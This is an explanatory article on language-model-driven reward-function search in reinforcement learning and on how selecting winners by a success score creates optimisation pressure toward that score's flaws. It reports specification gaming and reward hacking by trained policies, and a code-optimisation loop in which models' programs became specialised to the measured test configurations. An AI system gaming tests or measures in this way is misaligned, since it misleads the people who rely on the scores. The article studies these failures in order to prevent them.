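# Selecting generated reward code by its training results: how the success score becomes a target, and how to test the winner

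## How a search over reward code works and where the success score enters

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a controller, called the policy, which maps what an agent observes to what it does. At each step, the agent, such as a simulated robot, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Over thousands or millions of steps, training changes the policy to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less. The reward function is the code that computes the reward at each step. The learning algorithm has no other information about the task, so it optimises a bad reward function as readily as a good one.

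In automated reward design, a language model writes many candidate reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one, and the search keeps the reward whose policy does best on some measure of success. Designers keep that measure out of the reward code, but it still shapes the outcome.

### Why designers keep two numbers

The obvious reward for a task is whatever the designer will check at the end, such as 1 if the robot opened the cabinet and 0 if it did not. Such a reward is sparse. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Allievi, Stone and colleagues, 2023) notes that sparse metrics can be hard to learn from and that practitioners often replace them with dense ones. An untrained policy moves mostly at random, so it hardly ever opens the cabinet. It receives 0 at nearly every step, and the learning algorithm cannot tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly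 worse one. A dense or "shaped" reward gives credit for partial progress, with a little for bringing the hand near the handle, more for gripping it, and still more for pulling.

A bare success measure also doesn't specify how the agent should succeed. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that should travel as far or as fast as possible. It might run while flailing its arms, or roll along the ground. So practitioners add terms for energy use or an upright torso, adjust the weights between terms, retrain, watch the result, and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating this process, reports that researchers sometimes call it "graduate student descent". *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning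 researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal.

The designer therefore has two numbers. The reward is given at every step and guides learning. The fitness score, F, is computed after training and measures how well the finished policy did the job, such as its success rate, the distance it covered, or how long it kept a pole balanced.

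### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this separation into a formal problem. They took the idea from evolution. Natural selection acts on reproductive success, but an animal's own reward signals concern nearer things such as food and water. Take an agent, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is then the one that gives the highest expected fitness. In the notation that later work on reward code uses:

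$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration and $M$ is the environment. $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm produces when it trains in $M$ with the reward $R$, and $F$ scores that policy. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over training runs, because the same reward yields a different policy, with a different score, under a different training seed (the random starting conditions of a run). The formula does not require $R$ to resemble $F$.

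A toy world built by Singh and colleagues shows how much the best reward function can differ from the fitness function used to score it. The world is a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for every time step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. In effect, it penalized thirst, which the fitness function ignores. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one did the same, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions made water so attractive that the agent kept its thirst down but ate too seldom.

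Selection on F was useful here because it revealed that drinking helps an agent eat. But a reader who saw only the winning reward would not guess that only food counted.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this kind of search with strict shaping, which adds to the task's reward without changing which policy is best. A reward search can change the best policy, because it looks for a new problem that is easier to solve and has a solution close to the original one. The gains come from this freedom, but it also removes any guarantee that the policy trained under the new reward does the original task.

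Singh and colleagues tested every candidate reward, which is practical only for small sets of simple rewards. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) instead evolved reward functions as small programs. AutoRL, by Faust and colleagues, reused the terms of a benchmark's existing reward and tuned their weights. It trained up to 1,000 agents and kept the policy with the best task score.

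### Eureka, step by step

Much of the later work builds on Eureka. Ma and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4, propose rewards as code, so that the search could change the whole function and not only the weights inside a template. The inputs are a short task description ("To make the humanoid run as fast as possible"), the environment's source code, and a fitness function F, which in their experiments came with the benchmark.

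1. A script extracts the part of the environment's code that defines what the agent observes and puts it into the prompt. The benchmark's own hand-written reward, the reference reward, stays out. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns the total reward and, separately, the value of each component.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards independently of one another. Some of them crash. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
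3. For each working candidate, a standard learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains one policy. Its settings are the benchmark's defaults, which suit the reference reward.
4. Eureka computes F for each trained policy and picks the candidate with the highest value.
5. A summary of that candidate's training goes back to the language model. It lists the values of F and of every reward component at intervals during training, with some advice on reading them. If a component barely moves, for example, the learner cannot optimise it as written, and the model should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
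6. The language model writes 16 new candidates as revisions of the winner, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds the search returns the best reward from any round.

Step 3, which trains one policy by reinforcement learning under one reward, is the inner loop, and everything around it is the outer loop. Ma and colleagues ran the outer loop five times per environment, starting fresh each time, and used the best of the five runs for most of their results. One task could therefore use up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidate rewards.

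To save space, Eureka keeps only the latest winning reward and its training summary in its conversation with the language model. The next prompt includes nothing from the round's other 15 candidates, so the search carries information from one round to the next only through the reward that F picked.

In a sample reward from Ma and colleagues for turning an object towards a target orientation, one term increases as the object's orientation approaches the target, and another depends on the distance between fingertips and object. Over successive edits, the model changed a constant in the rotation term, replaced the raw distance with an exponential of it capped between 0 and 1, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. None of these terms counts successes, but F for the benchmark's two single-hand tasks of this kind is the number of consecutive successes, where a success means an orientation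 error below 0.1.

Revising earlier attempts helped more than writing the same total number from scratch. When Ma and colleagues had the model write 32 first attempts in a single round, the best did worse than the best after two rounds of 16.

### One round in numbers

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements Eureka and thirteen other published methods in one benchmark, BIRD, and describes one round from a run. The task, pressing a button with a robot arm, comes from Meta-World, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks. BIRD runs Eureka with 8 candidates per round instead of the original 16. All eight passed the checks for working code, and each was used to train one PPO policy for a million environment steps.

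The policy trained under reward A succeeded at the task 89% of the time, while the one trained under reward H never succeeded. Eureka kept A and gave the language model a record of how the values of A's components, including terms for reaching, pressing and centring, changed during training. The model then returned a revised version, A′.

The same prompt produced both rewards, and both passed the code checks. Only training revealed the difference between them, which is the basic argument for searching. But the round trained only one policy per reward. The 89-point gap between best and worst is probably more than chance, though one run of each is not enough to confirm that, and it is certainly not enough to show that A was better than the reward that came second.

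### Where F acts

The success score F enters the search most visibly through the choice among candidates. Eureka picks the candidate with the highest F in each round, replaces the stored best only if that winner beats it, and chooses again across the five restarts.

F also reaches the language model as text. Eureka's feedback prompt reports success rates over the course of training, and its first piece of advice is to rewrite the entire reward function if those rates are always near zero. The language model, unlike the agent, therefore receives the score and can write reward code to raise it.

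Ma and colleagues tested part of this channel by removing the component values from the feedback, leaving only F, and keeping selection unchanged. The average normalised score on their Isaac tasks, nine simulated robot environments, fell by 28.6%, and the loss was much greater on the higher-dimensional tasks. (On this scale, 0 is the result of training directly on F and 1 is the result of training on the reference reward.) They attribute the drop to F's lack of "credit assignment", meaning that the model can learn from F that a reward failed, but not which part of it was at fault.

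The 28.6% does not measure the value of showing F to the model, because the model saw F in both versions. Measuring that would require a version that keeps the component values and removes F. BIRD comes closer to this comparison. It tested thirty design choices, and only four clearly helped. Adding F to the feedback was not one of them. This result is inconclusive and does not rule out an effect, but it suggests that F may matter more through selection than through the feedback text.

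The remaining way F enters is easier to overlook. It is the choice of which checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training), or which run, represents a reward. A policy's score can rise and then fall during training. If the search credits each reward with the highest F that its policy reached at any checkpoint, it has already selected on F once before comparing the candidates. BIRD treats this choice as a separate setting. It also offers the option of taking the checkpoint where the policy earned the most under its own candidate reward, which does not use F. Anyone who reports the best checkpoint of the best run is selecting on F too, even after the search has ended.

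Systems differ in which of these routes they use. A supervised reward search, such as Eureka, uses the benchmark's own score, which an unsupervised search has no access to. CARD, one of the methods in BIRD, gives the language model the benchmark score but does not rank candidates by it. RDA, an unsupervised method, has a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) rate how fully each policy completed the task from frames of its behaviour, and ranks candidates by that rating. The rating is still a fitness score, because it determines which candidates survive, and selection will optimise for it just as it does for a success rate.

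### Why the pressure is hard to see

The agent trained under reward A was rewarded for reaching, pressing and centring, and never received its success rate. Someone who audits A's code can find those terms and argue about whether they are sensible, but the code doesn't contain the success score used to select A or the seven rewards that lost.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that selection is a form of optimisation, alongside changes to a model's weights and changes to its prompts. If a score contains errors, keeping the high scorers can be enough to concentrate on those errors, even if nothing in the process represents them. Wahi is writing about the outputs of language models, but the argument also applies to reward code. In the humanoid example, with forward progress as F, suppose that two of 16 candidate rewards penalise falling too weakly, that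 the policies trained under them learn to roll, and that rolling is faster than running. The search keeps one of the two, and the next 16 candidates are all revisions of it, even though no line of its code rewards rolling and the language model did not write it to produce rolling.

That example is hypothetical, but Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran a very similar search on code for graphics processors, scored mainly on speed. Three leading language models proposed revisions, and the loop kept a new version only if it beat the old one on a fixed set of test configurations. Nobody prompted the models to game the test. Even so, 16 of the 53 programs that improved on the test configurations did not show the improvement on a configuration that the search had never measured. For two of the 16, the hardware left no room for a further speedup. Most of the others had become specialised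 to the test configurations. One winner ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the measured configurations but 0.90 times as fast on the new one.

Gallego attributes this to selection pressure alone. That is a little too strong, because the models also read their scores for each configuration after every round, and this text could have influenced them too. There is good evidence, though, that the models were not told to cheat, and that is the part that also applies to rewards.

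In most of Gallego's cases, a careful reader could have caught the problem because the program contained an explicit branch for the test's own settings. In one case without such a branch, the model had rewritten a shared subroutine, which made the program 2.10 times as fast as the original under the measured conditions but 0.34 times as fast under the others. Those other conditions did not appear in ten rounds of the model's written reasoning. Reward code is closer to this case, because F scores a policy's behaviour, and the code that a reviewer can inspect affects that behaviour only through a whole training run.

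### Three ways a winner can disappoint

The formula for the reward design problem contains an average, a learning procedure and a score, and a search can go wrong at each. The search estimates the average from a single training run, which favours whichever candidate drew a good seed, so the winner may have been lucky. The winner may also have overfitted to the learner, meaning it works well in the learning setup used in the search (the algorithm, its settings and the environment) but poorly in others. Finally, there may be a gap between score and intent, where the winner does well on F but F measures something other than what the designer wanted.

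These failures call for different tests. Retraining under fresh seeds will expose a lucky winner but not the gap, because if rolling is the fastest way to score, the humanoid will tend to roll under the new seeds too.

How much a failure matters also depends on whether the user wants to keep the trained policy or the reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) raises the possibility that the rewards from its own search system, LEARN-Opt, overfit the seed used in the search and do not generalise. It adds that this is no problem for someone who only wants a good policy. That seems right as long as the policy's score comes from enough fresh evaluation episodes, because the user can then discard the reward. Overfitting remains a problem for someone who plans to reuse the reward on next year's robot. The gap between the success score and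 what the user intended affects both users.

AutoRL produced an early, harmless example of that gap. Faust and colleagues ran their search with two fitness scores, the benchmark's standard return and a simple measure of the task, such as the height reached by a humanoid that should stand up. Selecting on the standard return gave the highest standard return in 13 of 16 comparisons, as expected. On video, neither humanoid stands up. The one selected for standard return jumps and falls over in a loop, while the one selected for height rises steadily to just above kneeling.

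## Choosing the score that decides which reward survives

Anyone who runs a reward search has to choose the score F before training the first policy. Benchmark environments come with their own scores, but these measure quite different things, as the four benchmarks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* show. On Meta-World, an episode is a success if the environment's success flag is on for at least one of 500 steps, so a robot that opens a drawer and then knocks it shut still succeeds. For the simple simulated bodies of Gym MuJoCo, the score is a physical quantity such as distance travelled or time spent balanced. Assistax simulates care tasks, such as feeding a patient or scratching an itch. Its score in the paper is the fraction of steps on which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a condition. On HumanoidBench's walking task, the score is average forward speed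 as a fraction of 1 metre per second.

On Meta-World, BIRD's supervised searches ranked candidates by the success flag. On the other three benchmarks, they ranked candidates by the total reference reward that each trained policy collected, so the reference reward was the F of those searches.

### What selection on F removes

F can expose a loophole in a candidate reward. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a simulated task in which two robot hands have to open a pair of scissors. The language model added a reward term for the scissors being open. The policy learned to hold them slightly open, which earned reward at every step without completing the task. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a policy does well on a measure as written but fails at what the designer meant.

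If F is the success rate, the search automatically drops the reward function that produced the scissors policy, because that policy has a low success rate however much of its own reward it earns.

Yang and colleagues counted how often such loopholes appeared in two searches, Eureka and URDP. URDP adds Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for tuning numbers, to the language model's revisions. Across 20 simulated hand-manipulation tasks, 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of URDP's led to specification gaming. Another 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal, so both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero.

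Of all the reward functions that the search generated, 10.4% had a loophole. This is not the chance that Eureka returns a reward with a loophole, because the search discards most of the functions it generates. At that rate, a round of 16 candidates contains one or two with a loophole, and ranking by success rate will usually eliminate them. But when a task is so hard that no candidate succeeds, the search still has to pick one, and F does little to rule out those with a loophole.

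The count also misses the failures that matter most when choosing F, because Yang and colleagues identified gaming by a high reward together with a low success rate. A policy that exploits the success measure itself has a high success rate, so their test would class it as healthy. Their figures show that the one model they used for every method, a version of DeepSeek-V3, fairly often writes rewards with loopholes, but not how often a search returns a policy that games F.

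When the loophole is in F, selection promotes the policy that exploits it, as in the earlier example of the rolling humanoid. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds that this depends on what the measure counts. A penalty for changing lanes usually goes with good driving, but it also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian room, so optimising against it hard enough makes the driving worse. Fuel cost is different because the designer actually wants to save fuel, and with the right weight on it, the policy will not accept a collision to do so.

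Their rule for designers is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." The candidate rewards in a reward search can break this rule freely. They are full of hints about how to do the task, such as bringing the hand near the handle, and a misleading hint lowers the candidate's F. Nothing in the search checks F this way, so a hint in F is much more dangerous than the same hint in a candidate reward.

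### How well benchmark scores match human ratings

The best evidence on whether benchmark scores measure what people want from a searched policy is a small human study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips from 22 tasks between them. Each clip shows one episode of a policy that one of the compared search methods produced, and is paired with the benchmark score for that episode. The authors chose clips that covered a range of scores within each task. The raters watched the clips in random order without knowing which method had produced each one, but they knew the study's purpose.

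They rated two things on five-point scales. Completion is how fully the robot achieved the task. Naturalness is how closely its behaviour matched the way the rater expected the task to be done. (For Gym MuJoCo they rated completion only.)

The study measures agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the clips in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, but they had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. Rank correlation also ignores differences in strictness, and the two raters gave the same completion rating only 42% of the time. Some of the disagreement on naturalness arises because each rater is inconsistent. When a rater saw a clip a second time without warning, the new naturalness rating correlated with the old one at 0.71, compared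 with 0.91 for completion.

Completion ratings matched benchmark scores much more closely on some benchmarks than on others. The means below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
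| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.76 |

The means in the bottom row are nearly equal only because two errors in opposite directions offset each other. The raters were more generous than the benchmark on Assistax and much harsher on HumanoidBench.

The causes differ too. On Assistax, the arm reaches the patient and holds a plausible pose, but the camera is often too far away to show whether the tool is touching the target. The raters probably overestimated success there, and the benchmark, which measures contact directly, was probably more accurate. On HumanoidBench, the reference reward is high for upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling, so the score is more likely to be wrong there. A low correlation between F and human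 ratings is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

Naturalness ratings correlated less strongly with the benchmark score than completion ratings did. Over the 214 clips with both a naturalness rating and a benchmark score, the correlation was 0.47. It was 0.71 for Meta-World alone and 0.29 for Assistax. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (15%) had low naturalness ratings.

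The humanoids are the most striking case. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The videos show these nine flailing frantically. But the raters found almost every humanoid unnatural, including the low scorers. Of their 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. A high score on this reward is therefore no evidence of normal walking, but these results don't show that higher scores go with stranger movement.

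Reinforcement learning often finds odd solutions, so the learning might have been at fault rather than the reward. To rule this out, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. Since neither policy came from learning or a search, the loophole must be in the reference reward itself, which BIRD's supervised searches used as F on these tasks.

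The most worrying policy, from Assistax's scratching task, did well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That is enough to cause severe pain, according to the international specification for robots that work alongside people. The same policy did poorly on Assistax's separate human preference reward. The benchmark therefore contained the information needed to catch this policy, but the reference reward did not give it enough weight.

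The study doesn't establish that searching made any of this worse, because it doesn't compare weak and strong selection, for example by having people rate the best of 2 candidates and the best of 40 on the same task. It pools policies from several methods, including unsupervised ones that never ranked by the reference reward, and it picked clips to cover the range of scores, so the 15% is not an estimate of how often a search's winner will look wrong. The paper hypothesizes that stronger searches will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This is plausible, since a search that tries more candidates has more chances to find the backwards hop.

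### Is a good score easier to write than a good reward?

The formal reward design problem has no gap between score and intent, because Singh and colleagues take the fitness function F as given and let it have any form. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes a designer who already has an objective for evaluating the agent's behaviour and only has to choose which reward to build into the agent. On this view, F is what the designer wants, so a policy that scores well on F cannot disappoint the designer.

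This makes sense for evolution, where nobody had to write down the fitness function, but a robot designer has to specify F and can get it wrong.

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call Eureka's reliance on a fitness function a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone able to design a good measure of fitness could arguably design an effective reward just as easily. They have in mind tasks like driving, where people recognise good behaviour but struggle to define it. Their own system asks people to compare videos instead.

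The argument conflates the difficulty of saying what good behaviour is with the difficulty of getting a learning algorithm to produce it. A reward function has to solve both problems, whereas F only has to rank finished policies. F can therefore be sparse and use quantities that the robot's own sensors don't provide. Checking whether a drawer is open takes one line of code, but a reward that teaches an arm to open it may take days to tune.

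BIRD's measurements support keeping the score F separate from the reward. BIRD compared each round's best reward with the reference reward, using a distance that ignores certain differences known not to change the best policy. On Meta-World, five rounds of search brought the rewards no closer to the reference on average, and closeness to the reference did not predict the benchmark score (correlation −0.08). Quite different reward functions can evidently do well on the same F, so a designer can write F without knowing which reward functions will work.

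REvolve's own results also count against the argument. Hazra and colleagues ran a version of their search, REvolve Auto, that selects rewards using a hand-written F. For a running humanoid, F depended only on staying upright and reaching a high average speed. For a robot hand opening a door, it depended on the number of steps to success. The search trained policies under 16 rewards in each of seven generations. People who had taken no part in the search then compared videos of the resulting policies with videos of policies trained on rewards written by experts. They preferred REvolve Auto's policies on all three tasks, including driving, where an exhaustive grid search had tuned the weights in the experts' reward. The gaps in Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players) were between 107 and 132 points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The results come from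 only two random seeds, but in these cases somebody wrote a usable F, and a search using it produced better behaviour than the experts' rewards did.

The argument is much stronger when it comes to intent, because a designer who writes F no longer has to make the task learnable but still has to decide what to ask for. A designer who doesn't think of passenger comfort will leave it out of F, just as they would have left it out of a hand-written reward. The human evaluators rated the policies from the human-judged search higher still, which suggests that the hand-written scores left something out.

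### What each kind of score leaves out

The simplest choice is binary success, averaged over episodes. It is easy to check and gives no hints about how to do the task. In BIRD's tests, ranking candidates by task success was one of the four design choices that clearly helped. Part of that benefit is circular, because six of the nine test tasks came from Meta-World, where success was also the final grade.

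Binary success doesn't measure how the robot succeeded. If one successful step is enough, as on Meta-World, it also ignores what happens after that step. The choice between candidates is arbitrary when every candidate in the first round scores 0%, or when several score 100%, even if one of those is far gentler than the others. BIRD's published methods had already reached 100% on six of the ten Meta-World tasks.

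A score with a ceiling has an advantage, though. Once several policies succeed every time, the more violent ones can't score higher on F. A score such as speed has no ceiling unless the designer caps it, so if a policy can gain a little speed by straining its motors, the search will tend to select the rewards that let it.

A dense composite score adds or multiplies several measurements. HumanoidBench's reference reward for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, forward velocity and low effort. Such a score lets the designer ask for several things at once and separates candidates that would tie on binary success. But the designer has to choose the weights or the form of each term, and a policy can make up for failing at one by excelling at another. Terms can also overlap. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both count the same dent.

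Knox and colleagues developed sanity checks for reward functions, several of which work equally well on F. In the simplest check, the designer describes two episodes that everyone would rank the same way and calculates the score of each. For driving, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher.

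A second check finds how much risk a score tolerates. Take three outcomes: a bad one A, a safe one B in which nothing happens, and a good one C. There is some probability $p$ of the good outcome at which the score is indifferent between gambling and staying safe:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Here $G$ is the score of a single episode. Suppose that a completed trip scores 1, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −10. A penalty ten times the size of the prize sounds strict. But the equation gives $p = 10/11$, so this score ranks a car that crashes on one trip in twelve above a car that never leaves the garage. When Knox and colleagues converted the published reward functions into kilometres per collision, not one of the nine demanded safer driving than their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.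 (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this hardly matters.)

These checks need no training, whereas one full BIRD search trains 40 policies. BIRD's backwards hopper is the same kind of test, and a designer can copy the idea by scripting the laziest or most absurd behaviour that might satisfy F and running it in the simulator to see what it scores. If rocking in place scores well, the score needs fixing before the search starts.

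When a designer can name a specific danger, they can add a limit on it, such as a maximum force or a bound on jerky movement. How well the limit works depends on how it enters the score. Assistax's reference reward already had terms for contact force and speed, yet the policy that pressed with 3 kilonewtons still scored well, probably because a brief spike has little effect on a total taken over a long episode. A score that counts the fraction of good steps would have the same problem, since one violent step in an episode of 1,000 would lower it by at most 0.001. A rule that fails the whole episode if the force ever exceeds the limit would have failed the episode with the 3-kilonewton press.

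If such a rule is strict, every candidate in the early rounds may fail, leaving them tied at zero again. The designer could break these ties by ranking the failures according to how far they exceeded the limit. The rule also depends on how accurately the simulator estimates force. It doesn't cover dangers that nobody listed, and it doesn't favor a policy well inside the limit over one that just meets it.

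The last option keeps F and changes the prompt. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka to robots that learn in simulation and then have to work in the real world. They noticed that a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally. Selecting on that score therefore favours reward functions without safety terms, such as a penalty on large motor torques. They considered adding safety terms to the winning reward by hand, but a term that is too large can make the robot so cautious that it barely moves. Instead, they prompted the language model to include terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable qualities from the start, so that it would balance them against the rest of the reward.

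The DrEureka paper tested the resulting policies on a small four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. The policy from plain Eureka did not move forward at all (0 m/s). DrEureka's full method averaged 1.66 m/s, but it also trained policies under randomly varied physics, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety instruction. A better comparison is with DrEureka's reward trained without the varied physics, which reached 1.21 m/s. Plain Eureka had no varied physics either, so most of the difference between 0 and 1.21 m/s presumably comes from the safety instruction, though some of it could be the luck of a particular search, since the comparison sets one searched reward against another.

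The instruction clearly helped, but unlike the other options, it changes which rewards the language model proposes. The search still selects the candidate with the highest F in simulation, and Ma and colleagues left F unchanged. If all 16 candidates contain a torque penalty and driving the motors harder still raises the score, the candidate with the weakest penalty has an advantage, and if it wins, the next round starts from it. The repeated instruction favours safety while selection may work against it, and F doesn't measure which effect is stronger. Someone who relies on a safety instruction should measure the final policy's torque and smoothness separately. If those measurements matter enough to reject a winner, they probably belong in F as well.

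Watching the winner on video may show the designer that even a carefully tested F is wrong. Knox and colleagues are generally wary of adjusting a reward function after watching what an agent learns, because the adjustments can end up suiting one learning algorithm. They make an exception when the behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the task's measure should be. For example, a designer who sees a humanoid hop backwards may realise that F never required it to face forwards. F is computed on finished policies, so if the search has saved them, the designer can rescore them all under the corrected F without retraining, and may find that a reward that lost under the old score produced the better walker.

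## Working out how strongly the search selects

A search reports the highest of many noisy measurements of F, which is usually too high even if F is well chosen. The size of the error depends on how many measurements the search compared and how noisy they were. The number of comparisons also determines how strongly the search selects for candidates that exploit flaws in F, so anyone judging a winner should first work out how many comparisons the search made.

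### Counting the maxima

Every step that keeps the highest F adds to the number of candidates the winner was chosen from. In Eureka, the winner of a round is the best of 16 candidates, the winner of a run is the best of 80, and the final reward for a task can be the best of 400.

The search also selects among checkpoints, which is easier to miss. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a robot hand turns an object. The ten values in the feedback rise from 0.00 to 8.83 during training, but the search scored the reward at 9.29, the highest value at any point. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time, has stopped improving, and is evaluated at ten checkpoints with 100 episodes each, each estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The best of the ten will then average about 77%. Taking the highest value inflates every candidate's score by a similar amount, so it distorts the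 ranking less than it distorts any score quoted later.

Researchers can also use F to select the search itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces ERA-U, an unsupervised search that doesn't use F to select rewards, but the researchers chose its settings by comparing the task success of 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The last configuration beat its starting point, RDA, by 0.21 on those four tasks. ERA-U still ranked near the top overall when the researchers left out every task they had used in development, so choosing the settings this way doesn't fully explain its lead.

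A comparison between methods can mislead if one tries more candidates than the other. Eureka tried up to 400 candidates per task, while L2R, an earlier method in which a language model fills in a reward template, tried 80. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka was ahead after its first round, when both methods had tried equally many rewards, so the extra candidates don't explain that early lead. The human-written rewards count as one candidate each, although the experts who wrote them presumably tried many versions first.

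### How much of the winner's lead is luck

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example by the decision analysts Smith and Winkler. Someone estimates the values of three options, all worth zero, and picks the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. In a search, this bias is called the winner's curse.

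Candidate rewards do differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is real. Let $q_i$ be the true quality of candidate $i$, meaning its average F over many training seeds. Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $t$. A single training run measures it with an independent, normally distributed error $\varepsilon_i$ that has mean zero and standard deviation $s$:

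$$F_i = q_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$. Write $e(n)$ for the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.85 for three, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. The expected score of the best of $n$ candidates is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i F_i\right] = \mu + e(n)\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$$

Now take any candidate that scored above the mean. Its lead comes from two independent sources, and on average each source contributes in proportion to its variance. The real share is therefore $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$. This holds for every candidate given its score, including the winner:

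$$\text{real gain} = e(n)\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{luck} = e(n)\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same split for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version.

For example, suppose the average candidate succeeds 55% of the time, with $t = 0.10$ and $s = 0.05$. Then 80% of any lead over that average is real.

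| Independent candidates | $e(n)$ | Winner's measured score | Winner's true quality | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The best of 16 candidates gains about 0.16 in true quality and 0.04 from luck, and the best of 80 gains about 0.22 and 0.05. Searching longer is worthwhile here, because the extra 64 candidates add about 0.06 in quality and only 0.01 in luck. But reporting the best of 80's score of 0.82 as its quality would be a mistake, because its true quality is 0.77.

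Noisier training inflates the winner's score more. If $s$ is 0.10, equal to $t$, the best of 80 candidates scores 0.89, but its true score is only 0.72. A search that trains one policy per candidate can't distinguish these cases, because $t$ and $s$ both add to the spread between scores. Training a sample of the candidates twice separates them. Half the average squared difference between two runs of the same reward estimates $s^2$, and subtracting that from the variance of single-run scores estimates $t^2$.

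Training every candidate twice may even make sense. Suppose the budget allows 80 training runs. With $s = 0.10$, training 40 candidates on two seeds each gives a winner with an expected quality of 0.73, about the same as the 0.72 from 80 candidates with one seed, and the amount luck adds to the winner's score falls from 0.17 to 0.09. With $s = 0.05$, the second seed lowers the winner's expected quality slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75.

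Real scores aren't normally distributed. A success rate can't go above 1, and some generated rewards fail completely. In the button-pressing round described earlier, the candidates ranged from 0% to 89%, so the formula would treat nearly all of the winner's lead as real. That is reasonable when comparing a working reward with a broken one, but it's a poor guide for choosing between the best two. For that choice, a designer should estimate $t$ from the working candidates only. Hu and Tang also found that the normal model overstates the reliability of measured differences when a few candidates have extreme effects.

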